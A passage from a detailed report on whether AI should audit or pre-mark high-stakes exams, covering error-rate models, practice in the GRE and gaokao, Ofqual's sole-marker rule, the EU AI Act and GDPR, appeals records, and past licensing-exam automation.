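Combining e-rater's score with a person's did slightly better than using e-rater only to check the person's score, which is some evidence against limiting software to auditing. But the comparison was based on how consistent scores were from one sitting to the next. A candidate's grammar and vocabulary probably change little between sittings, so software that scores them could do well on this measure even if it largely ignored the quality of the argument.

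Hao (2026) reports in *AI-assisted Writing* that e-rater gave AI-generated GRE essays higher scores than human raters did. The essays used polished language, which e-rater rewards, but their reasoning was sometimes weak. Such an essay may cause an unnecessary second reading if e-rater only checks the human mark, but it raises the candidate's result if e-rater's score counts towards it.

PowerScore, a test-preparation company, says that ETS began using e-rater to check human scores in 2008. If the person's score and e-rater's differed by half a point or more, a second person scored the essay, and the candidate received the average of the two human scores. That rule would be a weak remedy in a licensing exam, because if the first examiner is three marks out and the second is exactly right, the average is still 1.5 marks out. Letting a senior examiner replace the first mark would be better.

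In *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine*, Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) tested a biased auditor by introducing a bias into e-rater that imitated training it on a less able group of candidates. Checking with this version increased the need for adjudication by 5% to 8%, but the final scores agreed more closely with all-human scoring, probably because more essays received a second human reading. A biased auditor can therefore cost money without making results worse, although an AI that shares the examiners' bias would flag too few answers.

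In ETS's *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section*, Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman (2017) later argued for replacing the check then in use with a combination of the human and machine scores. PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, another test-preparation guide, describes the GRE as averaging the two scores when they closely agree. If that is right, ETS has moved from an AI audit to parallel marking.

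These studies tested versions of e-rater that predate today's LLMs, on a test with no pass mark. They show that an audit can work at scale, but not how many wrong passes and fails it would prevent in a professional exam.

### AI checks in China's university entrance exam

Several Chinese provinces now use AI to monitor the marking of the gaokao, the national university entrance exam. Two people already mark each written answer independently, so the AI adds a check without replacing a marker.

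In Guangdong, 6,197 teachers marked the June 2026 exam. The deputy head of the province's examination authority said that AI helps check the quality of their marking (Lin Jie, 2026, *广东高考评卷引入人工智能技术辅助质检*, China Youth Daily). The marking system also gives teachers sample scripts at intervals, and they can continue only if they mark these acceptably.

Yang, Wang and Cheng (2026) report in *“四评制”确保公正* that Jiangsu uses AI to monitor marking data in real time. If the first two marks for an answer are too far apart, a third person marks it. If the gap is still too large, a group of experts discusses the answer and decides.

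The clearest account is Xinhua's *走进2026年高考评卷点* (2026), which covers a marking centre in Chongqing. Li Ya, a deputy dean at Southwest University, told Xinhua that the system uses big data and AI to track each teacher's scoring over time, comparing recent marks with the teacher's earlier ones and with those of other teachers. This resembles the fifth step of an AI audit. A system that analyses only the marks can detect that a teacher has become harsher, but it would have to read a particular answer to detect that it deserved 12 instead of 8.

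None of these officials said whether the AI gives answers its own marks, which model it uses or how many errors it has found. The practice may not be universal. *分数如何“不差分毫”* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a China Education Daily report, describes double marking in Beijing and Yunnan that year without mentioning an AI check.

The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), issued in April with four other government bodies, calls for wider use of "intelligent grading", along with AI for setting and supervising exams. But according to the accounts from June, people still mark the written answers in the gaokao.

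### Which order leaves fewer errors?

A simple model can compare an AI audit with AI pre-marking in which people check every answer. When the AI marks first:

remaining error rate = AI error rate × (1 − catch rate) + (1 − AI error rate) × wrong-override rate

The first part counts the AI's serious marking errors that checkers miss. The rest counts acceptable marks that checkers make seriously wrong. When people mark first:

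remaining error rate = human error rate × (1 − flag rate × correction rate) + (1 − human error rate) × false-flag rate × wrong-change rate

Here the flag rate is the share of the examiners' serious errors that go to adjudication after comparison with the AI, and the correction rate is the share of these flagged errors that the adjudicator corrects. The false-flag rate is the share of acceptable marks that go to adjudication, and the wrong-change rate is the share of those marks that the adjudicator makes seriously wrong.

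Suppose the AI gets 6% of marks seriously wrong, checkers catch half of these errors, and they spoil 1% of acceptable marks. Suppose also that unaided examiners get 8% seriously wrong. The audit flags 70% of their errors and 10% of their acceptable marks, and adjudicators correct 90% of the flagged errors but spoil 2% of the acceptable marks they see. All these values are invented. For 10,000 answers, they give:

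| | AI first, people check everything | People first, AI audits |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in the first marks | 600 | 800 |
| Serious errors corrected | 300 | 504 |
| Acceptable marks made seriously wrong | 94 | 18 |
| Serious errors in the final marks | 394 (3.9%) | 314 (3.1%) |

The audit leaves fewer errors even though the examiners' first marks are worse than the AI's. It sends 1,480 answers, or about 15%, to adjudication.

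This example assumes that adjudicators correct 90% of the errors they see, while checkers catch only half. We would expect adjudicators to do better because they are more senior and know that two marks disagree. They also see errors more often, and people are better at finding errors when there are more to find. In this example, 38% of the answers adjudicators receive have a serious error, compared with 6% of those checkers receive. However, these reasons don't show how large the difference is.

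If checkers caught about 63% of the AI's errors, the two designs would be equally accurate. The online workers who checked greenhouse-gas figures did better than that on obvious errors and much worse on subtle ones, so the real rate could easily be above or below 63%. An exam body would have to measure how many errors its own checkers catch.

With a tighter flagging limit, the audit might catch 85% of the examiners' errors but also flag 25% of their acceptable marks. This would reduce the remaining error rate from 3.1% to 2.3% but double the share of answers sent to adjudication to about 30%. A licensing body might use a tight limit only for candidates near the pass mark.

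An audit can also bring automation bias back at the adjudication stage. If the screen labels one mark as the AI's, the adjudicator may give it too much weight, as some of the Greek teachers seemed to do when an AI mark was too harsh. To avoid this, the exam body could hide both marks or show them without saying which one is the AI's. Examiners might also take less care if they know an AI will look for their mistakes. The exam body could use seeded scripts to check whether their first marks had become less accurate.

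### What if the AI makes the same mistakes?

Like parallel marking, an audit misses errors that the AI and the examiner share, including any that come from a mistake in the mark scheme. The search for harsh and generous examiners also misses these errors, because the two sets of marks agree.

Suppose the 70% flag rate applies only to errors that the AI does not share, and the AI shares 30% of the examiners' serious errors. The overall flag rate then falls to 49% (0.7 × 0.7), and the error rate remaining after the audit rises from 3.1% to 4.7%, above the 3.9% for AI pre-marking in the example. The audit loses its advantage once the AI shares about 16% of the examiners' serious errors.

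Shared errors also harm AI pre-marking, since a checker who would have made the same mistake is unlikely to correct it. A fair comparison must therefore measure both the flag rate and the catch rate on realistic errors. If testers created the examiners' errors by changing correct marks at random, the AI would rarely share them, and the audit would seem more effective than it is.

Williamson warns that a model trained on human-marked answers can learn the markers' biases. Such a model may agree closely with examiners, which is useful in an AI marker, but be a poor auditor because it may not disagree with them when they are wrong. A general LLM that works from the mark scheme does not learn from this exam's past marks, so its errors may be more independent of the examiners' errors, although it can have biases from its other training data.

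As with routing, the exam body can estimate how many errors it is missing by having senior examiners re-mark a random sample of answers the software did not flag, without seeing the first examiner's mark or the software's.

### What the audit costs

In the invented exam used earlier, an examiner takes 10 minutes to mark or adjudicate a script and 6 minutes to check an AI mark. If the AI audit sends 15% of scripts to adjudication, examiners spend an average of about 11.5 minutes per script. That is 15% more than for single human marking and nearly twice as much as for checking AI marks. These figures exclude the cost of the AI and its validation.

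The comparison between 3.1% and 3.9% is therefore a little unfair to AI pre-marking, because an exam body could use the time that pre-marking saves for a second check. If another person checked every answer, with the same rates as the first, the remaining error rate would fall to about 2.9%, for 12 minutes' work per script. That figure is probably optimistic, because both checkers would see the same AI mark and the second would be likely to miss many of the same errors.

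An AI audit saves time only if it replaces a second human marker. Two examiners take at least 20 minutes per script, and an exam that already uses double marking could save more than 40% of that time. On the GRE, the AI audit reduced human readings from two per essay to about 1.15. A professional exam that uses one examiner per answer would save no time and would be paying for the audit to improve marking quality.

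*Double Marker*, a service for mock GCSEs in English, shows how a similar comparison can save much more time if the AI's marks count. No More Marking's *Double Marker* guide says that an AI first ranks all the pupils' work by quality. Teachers then mark a small sample, about six or seven scripts each, without seeing the AI's results, and software uses their marks to convert the ranking into exam marks. The software also flags large disagreements, and a senior marker can overrule the AI. Fourteen schools tried the service in June and July 2026. Most answers get no human mark, despite the service's name, so it is closer to AI pre-marking with a checked sample than to an audit. A licensing body that has passed the wrong person cannot correct the mistake through later teaching, as a school can after a poor mock result.

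### Should AI be limited to quality assurance?

Ofqual wants exam boards to explore AI as a check on human marking, but not to let it decide marks alone. Its *Using AI in marking* (2026) calls AI promising for quality assurance and for training markers, but "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Jo Saxton, an earlier chief regulator, had already said that AI could help spot errors but was "miles off" being safe as a sole marker (Booth, *Ofqual*, Schools Week).

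Accuracy matters, but candidates also expect a trained person to judge their work. Ofqual worries that an AI's unreliable reasons could make it harder to resolve a challenge fairly. It argued in Tes that the risk to trust deserves as much attention as the promise of efficiency. An AI audit largely avoids these problems because a person is responsible for every final mark. An awarding body also needs less evidence about an AI that audits than about one that marks alone, according to research that Williamson cites, although a poor auditor could still give the body false confidence in its marking.

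Ofqual (2024) updated its approach to regulating AI on 16 July 2026. In a summary republished by BATOD, a professional association for teachers of deaf children, the regulator promised to enable safe innovation but said that "our regulatory approach remains the same" (*Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*).

*The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, welcomes the update but urges the sector to move "from policy to practice". It argues that exam bodies should compare AI with real human marking, which suffers from fatigue and drift, rather than with perfection. It also says they should make human oversight part of how they use AI, rather than treat the need for oversight as a reason to avoid AI. The association's members include technology providers, so some of them would gain from wider use.

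It is right to compare AI marking with real human marking, which is affected by fatigue and drift. But an AI audit is good at detecting both, so they are not in themselves a reason to let the AI mark first.

The association also cites a project in which AI marks agreed with moderated benchmark marks more than 91% of the time, across tens of thousands of answers. Software sent answers to people when confidence in the AI mark was low. The article does not say what kind of answers the project covered, how far the other marks were from the benchmark, or whether the 91% includes answers that people marked. The result could be excellent if nearly all the disagreements were of a single mark, but unacceptable for a licensing exam if many were serious.

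The case for going further gets stronger as AI improves. Suppose a newer AI makes serious errors on only 2% of answers, while the checkers perform as before. Among 10,000 answers, they would correct 100 errors and introduce 98, so checking every answer would reduce the total by only two.

But a better AI is also a better auditor. If it flagged 85% of the examiners' errors and only 5% of their acceptable marks, the audit would leave about 197 serious errors, compared with 198 for AI pre-marking with full checking and 200 for the AI alone. The designs would then be about equally accurate, and the exam body would have to weigh the cost of human marking against the value of letting candidates who fail get an explanation from the person who marked their work.

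## What do the rules require of the human in the process?

The rules in England and the EU cover when a person must be involved and what authority and information that person needs. None of them sets a minimum catch rate or a minimum time for checking an answer. An AI audit meets most of these requirements fairly easily, because an examiner has already marked the answer. AI pre-marking is harder to defend if checkers tend to accept the AI's marks without much thought.

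### England's rule against AI as the sole marker

In September 2023 Ofqual wrote to every awarding organisation it regulates (the bodies that set exams and issue certificates). It told them that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules. Ofqual's reasons were that the rules require human judgement in marking decisions and that AI marks could be biased, inaccurate or hard to explain.

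The requirement for human judgement comes from Ofqual's definition of an assessor. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023), a notice from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, quotes the definition as "A person who undertakes marking or the review of marking". The assessor uses a set of criteria to judge what level the candidate has reached. Because the definition includes reviews, an exam board could not leave an appeal to an AI either. Gateway also applies the rule to work that colleges and training centres mark themselves.

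The rule does not cover all marking software. Ofqual does not count computer marking as AI if human experts have clearly set the marking rules and the software cannot adapt beyond them. A program that checks answers against a list of accepted spellings of "oxygen" can therefore award marks on its own. An LLM does not qualify for this exemption, because experts write the mark scheme but do not control how the LLM applies it to each answer.

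AI pre-marking with full checking is compatible with the rule in principle, because the checker decides every mark. Ofqual's definition sets no minimum amount of checking, but it describes someone who uses criteria to make a judgement. A checker who clicks "accept" without reading the answer has not made a judgement, so an exam board could have a person's name against every mark and still, arguably, be using AI as its sole marker.

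The rule is also unclear about exams in which the AI and the examiner mark different criteria. In 2024 Ofqual referred to AI as a "sole marker", but on the page introducing its January 2026 working paper it used the phrase "sole mechanism for determining a student's mark" (Ofqual, 2026). An AI that marks only grammar is the sole marker of grammar, but it does not determine the whole mark. A board that wanted to split the marking this way could ask Ofqual's innovation service, which advises on how new ideas fit the rules.

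Using AI to audit marking raises no such difficulty. Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's chief regulator, told MPs in January 2026 that AI could check the quality of marking or "detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking", according to the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Work of the Office of Qualifications and Examinations Regulation* (2026).

Ofqual's update of 16 July 2026 changed the emphasis of its policy more than the rules. Ofqual now says in its summary that responsible use of AI could improve efficiency and productivity and promote growth, none of which it mentioned in the 2024 summary. The business secretary also joined the education and technology secretaries in requesting the paper. But Ofqual has kept its regulatory approach, so the ban on using AI as the sole marker still applies.

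Other countries may allow more than Ofqual does. RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* reports that some want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to permit. RM is adding AI marking to the assessment platform it sells, so it has an interest in wider use. A professional body that examines candidates in several countries might need a different process in each, or one process that meets the strictest rules.

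### Which professional exams does Ofqual regulate?

According to its 2025 to 2026 annual report, Ofqual regulates 248 awarding organisations and more than 10,190 qualifications (Ofqual, 2026). The qualifications include some that people need for a licence, such as those for door supervisors, and professional ones, such as the Association of Accounting Technicians' accounting courses.

Many well-known licensing exams are outside Ofqual's remit. The SRA is responsible for the SQE, and the General Medical Council oversees the exams that doctors take during specialist training, including MRCP(UK). Ofqual does not regulate university degrees either. Bodies outside its remit can adopt its rule as good practice, but they do not have to. A body that is unsure whether Ofqual regulates its qualification can check Ofqual's public register.

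### Is AI marking high-risk under EU law?

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that qualify, including evaluating learning outcomes in educational and vocational training institutions. The European Commission's guidance page *Education and vocational training* gives the example of a system that evaluates tests or exams and proposes grades that count towards a final result, which is almost exactly what AI pre-marking does.

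Adding a checker does not take the system out of the high-risk category under the draft classification guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. The Act requires human involvement in high-risk systems, but that involvement does not affect how a system is classified, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. The draft is not binding. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

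It is less certain that the category includes professional licensing exams. A medical college that trains and examines doctors looks like a vocational training institution, but a regulator that sets an exam without teaching anyone may not be one. However, the Commission explains on its page that these systems matter because they can affect a person's ability to earn a living, which is even more true of a licensing exam than of most school exams. The Commission also treats a language-learning app as outside the category, partly because it does not lead to a credential or certification. A licensing body would be wise to assume that the Act classes its AI marker as high-risk.

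The Act can also affect British bodies and their suppliers. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it applies to companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based. It also applies to organisations outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU, so a UK body that examines candidates in Dublin could come under it.

### Do the exemptions cover an AI audit?

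A system on the Annex III list can escape the high-risk category if it does only certain limited tasks. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* sets out the relevant article, which also requires a supplier that relies on an exemption to document its reasons. Two of the exemptions matter most for marking:

- **Narrow procedural tasks.** The Commission's example is a calculator that averages a student's grades using fixed weights. Software that adds up examiners' marks would probably qualify, but an AI that decides the marks would not.
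- **Checks on completed human work.** A system can be exempt if it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions and is not meant to replace or influence a finished human assessment without proper human review.

One of the Act's recitals (the introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose) applies the second exemption to a system that learns a teacher's grading pattern and later checks whether the teacher has departed from it. The Commission's page gives a similar example, in which a person investigates each anomaly and the software never changes a grade.

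The part of an AI audit that looks for harsh, generous or inconsistent examiners fits this example well. The part that compares two marks for the same answer fits less clearly, because the AI has to evaluate the candidate's work itself. The case for exempting it is that the examiner has already finished marking and a senior examiner reviews every flag. But a system that profiles people cannot use any of the exemptions. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about a person, and a lawyer could argue that marking a candidate's answer does that.

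An audit used to monitor examiners might also fall into a different high-risk category. Annex III covers some uses of AI to evaluate people's performance at work, an area that the e-Assessment Association's *EU AI Act* describes as close to many current uses of AI in assessment. An exam body that uses its audit to decide which examiners to retrain or stop from marking should check whether this category applies.

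### What must a checker be able to do?

The AI Act's article on human oversight requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system does well and badly, and watch for faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system.

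The exam body, as the user of the system, must assign the checking to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

For AI pre-marking, this means checkers need to know the subject, know what kinds of error the AI makes and be free to change any mark. An exam body would weaken that freedom if it questioned checkers whenever they changed a mark but never when they accepted one. However, the article is about what checkers are able to do. Even if a supplier warned checkers about automation bias and gave them an override button, they might still miss most of the subtle errors.

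These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to a timeline updated in October 2026 in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

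One reason for the delay is that the technical standards for meeting the duties are late. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on how suppliers manage quality, so an exam body has no agreed standard for judging whether a checking screen meets the oversight article.

Organisations that use AI already have a milder duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. The European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that this replaced a stricter duty to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, which had burdened smaller organisations. Training checkers on the AI's known errors would be an obvious way to comply.

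### When is a human decision only a formality?

Data protection law applies to an exam body whether or not Ofqual regulates it. Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision to fail someone in a licensing exam would almost certainly have such effects.

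Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An exam body would struggle to show that AI marking is necessary when people can mark the exam. Consent is also doubtful if candidates cannot enter the profession without agreeing.

A 2023 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice makes it risky to assume that one click by a checker is enough to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores for how likely people were to repay loans. A lender refused an applicant, who then asked SCHUFA for information about the score. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal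 almost every time.

The case concerned two separate companies and a loan, so it does not settle how the rule applies to an exam. But AI pre-marking is closely comparable, especially if an outside supplier produces the marks. If checkers almost always confirm the AI's mark, a candidate could argue that the AI made the decision.

A low override rate alone would not prove this. The exam body could answer the argument with its checkers' results on seeded scripts. Records of checking time could help or harm its case. If a letter takes three minutes to read and the checker accepted its mark after 20 seconds, the body would struggle to claim that a person had judged it.

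In an AI audit, the examiner decides the mark before anyone sees the AI's, so this argument is much weaker. It could still arise over flagged answers if adjudicators routinely adopted the AI's mark.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the EU-derived Article 22 with new provisions, which have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but organisations must consider how far the decision depends on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts.

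The new law also allows more solely automated decisions than before. The tightest limits now apply only to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. For other significant decisions, an organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. A UK licensing body outside Ofqual's remit might therefore be able to let an AI mark alone if it provided these safeguards.

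If the AI decided the result without meaningful human involvement, a failed candidate would have the right to contest it and have a person intervene. Accommodating that right would require a big change in an exam with grounds of appeal as narrow as the SQE's. A body that wants to keep its grounds narrow therefore has a strong reason to make sure its checkers actually judge the answers.

### One candidate's appeal

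Suppose a candidate scores 58 in a professional exam with a pass mark of 60. For one answer, a letter advising a client, the AI proposed 9 marks out of 20 and a checker accepted them. The candidate believes the letter recommended a valid legal remedy but got no credit for it.

In a school exam, the candidate could simply ask for a review. Bauckham told MPs that a candidate should be able to ask why an examiner awarded a mark, and to have "a different human being" look at the work. In an exam with the SQE's grounds of appeal, the candidate would have to show something like a material irregularity. The candidate might argue that no qualified person judged the letter.

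Universities may face the same argument. The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints in England and Wales, from considering matters of academic judgement. Jim Dickinson points out, in Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), that this rule protects an expert's opinion. Students can still challenge whether an expert ever formed an opinion, because that is a question of fact. Dickinson argues that a university could lose its protection if academics only sign off an AI's marks.

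The OIA has not yet ruled on a case like this. In the closest case Dickinson cites, an MBA student claimed that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to trust the marker's account over an AI-detection tool. A marker who had used AI would have to give a different account. The OIA does not cover professional bodies, but Dickinson's reasoning would apply to any appeal system that protects expert judgement and allows challenges to procedure.

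**What records must exist?** To answer the appeal, the exam body needs to reconstruct how the letter got its 9:

| Record | What it shows |
|---|---|
| The letter as typed, and the mark scheme used at the time | Whether the remedy deserved credit |
| The AI's mark and reasons, saved when it produced them | Whether the error began with the AI |
| The model version, settings and instructions | Which other candidates' answers the AI marked in the same way |
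| The checker's identity and qualifications, and the time spent | Whether a qualified person had time to read the letter |
| The checker's final mark and reason, plus any mark given before seeing the AI's | Whether the checker made an independent judgement |
| Any flags, second marks or adjudication | Whether anyone had already questioned the mark |

The exam body cannot rely on running the AI again, because the model may give a different mark or the supplier may have withdrawn it. From December 2027, the AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An appeal followed by a court case could easily last longer, so the body should keep its records until the time limit for legal action has passed.

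Candidates may be able to see some of these records. In the 2017 Nowak case, the EU's Court of Justice held that exam answers and examiners' comments on them are the candidate's personal data. UK law lets exam bodies withhold candidates' own answers, but not examiners' comments. An AI's mark and reasons would probably count as personal data too, so the exam body should expect candidates to find out if a checker overlooked a warning in the AI's explanation.

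**Who explains the mark?** The checker should explain it, using the mark scheme. The reasons the AI gives may not reflect how it reached the 9, and Bauckham told MPs that it is difficult to explain a mark from "an impenetrable black box". If the checker recorded no reason, the exam body would have to ask for it weeks later, when the checker may not remember the letter. In an AI audit, the examiner who marked the letter would explain the mark, and the AI's mark would matter only if it had led to a second look.

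The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a significant decision on a high-risk system's output. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It is unclear whether a candidate could use this right before December 2027. The EU did not postpone the right itself, but the law firm Steptoe lists Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, as delayed, and these include the rules that define high-risk systems.

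**May the reviewer see the AI's mark?** Ofqual's definition requires the reviewer to be a person but does not specify what that person may see. Seeing an earlier mark can help a reviewer, but it can also pull their own mark towards it (anchoring), which is a serious risk if the AI misread the mark scheme.

It would be safer for the reviewer to mark the letter first without seeing either earlier mark, then look at the full record before deciding. This takes longer than checking the existing mark of 9, but appeals are few enough that the total extra time should be small. If the reviewer gives the letter 12 and finds that the AI ignored a valid remedy, the candidate's total rises to 61, which is a pass.

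Bauckham raised a further problem with appeals against AI marks. If a person finds that the AI was wrong about one candidate, it may also have been wrong about others who never asked for a review. Exam boards already face a similar problem when an examiner misreads a mark scheme, but an AI's error could affect more candidates because the AI may have marked everyone's answers.

Good records make re-marking manageable. Suppose 3,000 candidates wrote the letter and a search finds that 90 of them recommended the same remedy. At 10 minutes each, examiners could re-mark those 90 letters in 15 hours, compared with 500 hours for all 3,000. The examiners should include letters from candidates who did not appeal. They should also include some letters that do not use the expected legal term, since a search for that term could miss candidates whose wording led the AI to mis-mark them.

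## What evidence should a professional body have before adopting it?

A professional body can meet every legal requirement and still license people who should have failed. Before it adopts AI marking, it needs evidence from its own exam that the whole process, including the checkers, gives candidates the right results. Williamson concludes that current research does not support the general use of AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, so the evidence must be specific to the exam's candidates, subject and types of question.

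Such evidence is harder to collect for professional exams. A specialist medical exam may have only 200 candidates per sitting, and only a few experts may be able to judge what mark an answer deserves. Williamson expects AI to be more viable where an exam repeats similar tasks with similar candidates, because the evidence is then worth paying for.

With a single pass mark, a change that prevents wrong passes often causes more wrong fails. Before it sees any test results, the body should therefore decide how many of each it would accept.

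### What have licensing exams done before?

Licensing bodies in North America were using software to mark complex answers long before today's LLMs. The table also includes a recent Australian pilot.

| Exam | What the software marked | What people did | Still used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accountancy (CPA) | Written business tasks | Marked a random 5%, and all written answers from candidates near the pass mark | No, the tasks ended in December 2023 |
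| US medical licensing, Step 2 Clinical Skills | Notes on patients | Marked the notes with lower machine scores | No, suspended in May 2020 and then dropped |
| US medical licensing, Step 3 | Decisions in simulated cases | Set the scoring criteria in advance | Yes |
| Medical Council of Canada, Part I | Written clinical answers | Oversaw the scoring | No, this part of the exam ended in 2025 |
| Australian teaching portfolios | Draft feedback and suggested scores | Decided every score | Pilot only |

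The accountancy exam has the clearest rule for candidates near the pass mark. By the time of Journal of Accountancy's *How the CPA Exam is scored* (2017), people automatically regraded all of a candidate's written answers if the candidate's score was close to the pass mark. They also marked a random 5% of the answers that the software had scored. The written tasks made up 15% of the score for one of the exam's four sections. Examiners built each scoring model from about 1,000 to 1,200 human-marked answers, according to Journal of Accountancy's *How the CPA Exam Is Scored* (2011). People marked new essays until there were enough answers to build a model.

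Regrading protected the candidates most likely to get the wrong result. The written tasks' low weight also helped, since an error of 10 points out of 100 on them moved the combined score by only 1.5 points. But neither article reports how close to the pass mark a score had to be to be regraded, or how often regrading changed a result. In 2011, an answer with more than one grader received the average of their scores. If the software counted as a grader, half of its error would have stayed in the mark.

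The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which owns the exam, planned to remove the written tasks in January 2024. *CPA Evolution* (Tims, 2024) reports that the section containing them ended in December 2023. The new exam uses multiple-choice questions and task-based simulations (TXCPA, *What Changes Are Coming to the 2024 CPA Exam?*, 2023). *Infrastructure changes to the CPA Exam in 2024* (AICPA, 2022) lists making the exam less complex to construct among the stated aims of the changes, but this is not evidence of how well the software marked.

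The United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) used software to find candidates who were clearly good enough. In Step 2 Clinical Skills, candidates saw 12 people trained to act as patients and wrote a note about each. Runyon, Harik and Barone (2022), in *“Cephalgia” or “migraine”?*, describe how the software worked:

1. Doctors listed the findings and diagnoses that a good note for each case should contain.
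2. The software searched for them, allowing for misspellings and for other wordings, such as "night cough" for "nocturnal cough".
3. A simple formula turned the matches into a score, so that examiners could trace every mark to words in the note.
4. Candidates passed this part without a doctor reading their notes if their combined score was far enough above the pass mark. Doctors marked the notes of the others, and any notes that the software had trouble processing.

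At ETH Zurich, a rule that sent only low AI marks to people for checking left most of the overly generous marks uncorrected. USMLE reduced this risk by setting its threshold for human review well above the pass mark. Its developers also preferred software that missed a finding to software that gave credit for one that wasn't there. Doctors would read some strong candidates' notes unnecessarily, but weak candidates were less likely to pass without a doctor reading theirs.

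Runyon and colleagues, who worked for the exam's developer, expected the software to spare doctors from marking more than 150,000 of about 330,000 notes a year. In their simulations, it could pass nearly 75% of candidates with no wrong results. They also checked for bias against demographic groups and found none, but their article gives no figures for this check. A professional body that relied on a similar check would need to see those figures.

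ECFMG's notice to candidates, *Computer-Assisted Scoring Coming to Step 2 CS*, describes a slightly different rule. From October 2019, doctors would also mark any note whose machine score was in the bottom half, and the candidate would receive the average of the two scores. The process had run for only about seven months when the pandemic stopped the exam. USMLE (2021) then announced that the exam would not return. In USMLE's *Discontinuing Step 2 Clinical Skills* (2021), an official says the pandemic, the cost and perceptions of the exam's value all contributed.

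Step 3 of the USMLE still uses automated scoring for simulated cases. According to Margolis and Clauser (2020), the cases had by then been part of the exam for nearly two decades. Candidates type orders for tests and treatments, and the simulated patient gets better or worse. USMLE's *Computer-based Case Simulations* explains that the scoring algorithms apply criteria from expert doctors. In one sample case, a patient with a collapsed lung needs immediate treatment, and a candidate who wastes time on a lung scan loses marks. This is a good precedent for software that applies experts' rules to recognisable actions, but a weak one for an LLM that interprets a letter of advice.

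In Canada, about 50 junior doctors used to spend up to three days marking an exam's written answers about clinical decisions. The Medical Council of Canada's *“Natural-language processing” makes marking fast yet accurate* describes how the Council automated this work, with doctors still overseeing it. The exam has used only multiple-choice questions since April 2025, according to the Council's *Clinical decision-making* page.

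Three licensing exams automated the marking of written tasks, and all three have since dropped those tasks. The published reasons for the American changes do not include marking errors, but cheaper marking was not enough to keep the tasks in the exams.

Of these precedents, only the Australian pilot used an LLM. In *AI-augmented judgement in teacher performance assessment*, Ersozlu, Ledger and colleagues (2026) asked six assessors to mark portfolios of the kind trainee teachers complete in their final year. Each assessor marked one portfolio unaided, then a different one with a tool built on GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. The tool quoted evidence, drafted feedback and suggested scores. Assessors were asked to form their own judgement before looking at its output.

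Marking took about 79 minutes without the AI and 13 with it, but the second portfolio may have been easier, and the times with AI are approximate. Assessors normally spend three to four hours on a portfolio, so in 13 minutes they may have read only part of it. The pilot had no reference marks, so it cannot show whether the scores were right. Its most useful finding for a licensing body is that several assessors said they had to slow down at borderline decisions, because a fluent draft could hide weak reasoning.

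### What should the evidence cover?

Testing specialists often organise evidence as a validity argument, which sets out each claim behind a result and the evidence for it. The Medical Council of Canada's *MCCQE Part I Annual Technical Report 2023–2024* follows Michael Kane's well-known version. For a licensing exam, the claims might be that marks follow the mark scheme, that another set of questions would give a similar result, and that people who pass are competent to practise. If an AI rewards answers for their length, it undermines the first claim and therefore the others.

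Williamson and colleagues list five kinds of evidence for automated marking:

- the software's abilities fit the purpose of the exam;
- its marks agree with human marks;
- its marks relate as expected to other measures of the candidates' ability;
- its accuracy carries over to other questions and versions of the exam;
- its effects on candidates, including particular groups, are acceptable.

The international guidelines on technology-based assessment call for a comparison with the old marking method. Williamson's paper for Ofqual adds that a body needs more evidence as the stakes rise and as the AI has more influence over results. It also says monitoring should cover how well the people and the AI work together.

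A professional body can save money by collecting this evidence in stages, starting with the cheapest tests and stopping if the AI fails one.

### Start with sound reference marks

At least two senior examiners should mark each test answer without seeing the AI's mark or each other's, then agree on a reference mark. They should keep the answers they found hard to agree on, because dropping them would make the AI look more accurate than it will be in the real exam.

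Errors in the reference marks also limit what the test can show. If 2% of the marks are seriously wrong, even a perfect AI will appear to make serious errors on 2% of answers. A second panel can estimate that error rate by re-marking a sample without seeing the agreed marks.

Having three senior examiners each mark 300 scripts is expensive. At 10 minutes a script, they would need 150 hours in total, plus time to discuss their disagreements.

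### Test the AI on the exam's own questions

The test answers should come from the body's own exam, and nobody should have used them to choose the model or improve its instructions. Otherwise the AI may do well only because its developers adjusted it to those answers.

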